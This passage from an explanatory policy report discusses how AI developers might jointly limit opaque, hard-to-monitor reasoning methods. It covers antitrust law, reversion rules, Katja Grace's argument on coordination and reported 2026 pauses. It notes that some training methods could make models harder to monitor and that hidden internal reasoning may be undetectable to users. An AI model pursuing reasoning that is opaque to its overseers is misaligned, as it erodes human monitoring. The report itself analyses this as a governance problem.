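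A limit on perplexity could also shift effort towards less readable methods. Once a developer reached the limit, it would have more to gain from improvements that perplexity does not capture, such as better chain-of-thought reasoning or more reinforcement learning. Some of these might make its models harder to monitor. Adding a shared test of monitorability could reduce this danger.

### How competition law affects an agreement

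Companies that agree to forgo a method may face legal trouble even if their only aim is safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

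Amodei has said that a real slowdown would require the government to give companies antitrust permission to coordinate, Infobae reports. The Business Times says it is unclear whether enforcers would allow this. Courts might be more lenient toward a promise to avoid one architecture than toward a promise to release fewer or weaker models, which looks much like a restriction on output. Avoiding one architecture is closer to following a technical standard, because companies can still compete in other ways. But courts could still object if avoiding it denied customers cheaper or better products.

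A safety motive is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept a defence based on the idea that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended a ban by arguing that competition pushes everyone towards dangerous methods would risk the same answer, though they could also argue that customers benefit from models that people can monitor.

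Lawfare points out that each developer can reduce its legal risk by deciding alone. Developers could in principle sustain a self-enforcing rule this way, each holding back as long as it saw no sign that the others had stopped. But without talking to one another, they would find it hard to settle which methods the rule covered, when it started or what counted as a breach. If they did talk, a court might infer an agreement from those conversations and what they did next.

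Reversion should add little legal risk, since a developer that resumes using a method is only competing again. Sharing information may add more, because competitors who exchange detailed research plans could also use them to coordinate prices or products. An evaluator that published only whether each company's models stayed below a certain depth would give rivals less to misuse.

A law could exempt a narrow agreement on opaque reasoning from antitrust rules and leave the developers to enforce it. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would go further, because it would eventually decide which models companies could sell. Even if developers wanted only legal certainty, lawmakers might combine it with supervision.

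### Is coordination easier than developers claim?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people give up on coordination too quickly. If winning a race would probably kill the winner too, a developer may have selfish reasons to stop even without a treaty. Grace also listed valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. In many of these cases, researchers, companies and the public restrained the technology through separate decisions rather than one grand agreement.

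The events of 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without a treaty, and employees who spoke out helped draw attention to the danger. Leaders who had treated a slowdown as unrealistic in January were publicly calling for one by September. Their companies' own experience of danger seems to have persuaded them faster than years of warnings.

Companies expect far more money from advanced AI than anyone expected from cloning people. The Business Times reports that a coordinated slowdown has little precedent in this industry. The Tribune reports that the race continued after Musk and hundreds of others called for a pause in 2023. The recent pauses lasted weeks or months, and no company is known to have given up a method that it believed would improve its models.

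Grace's reasoning also works best when everyone involved thinks the danger is large. A developer that considers opaque reasoning only slightly riskier than readable reasoning would not see using it as suicidal, even if it feared superintelligence in general. Several of Grace's examples also involve activities that are hard to conceal. Doctors, relatives and neighbours might notice a cloned child, whereas a customer who uses an AI model every day may be unable to tell how many times it repeats its layers.
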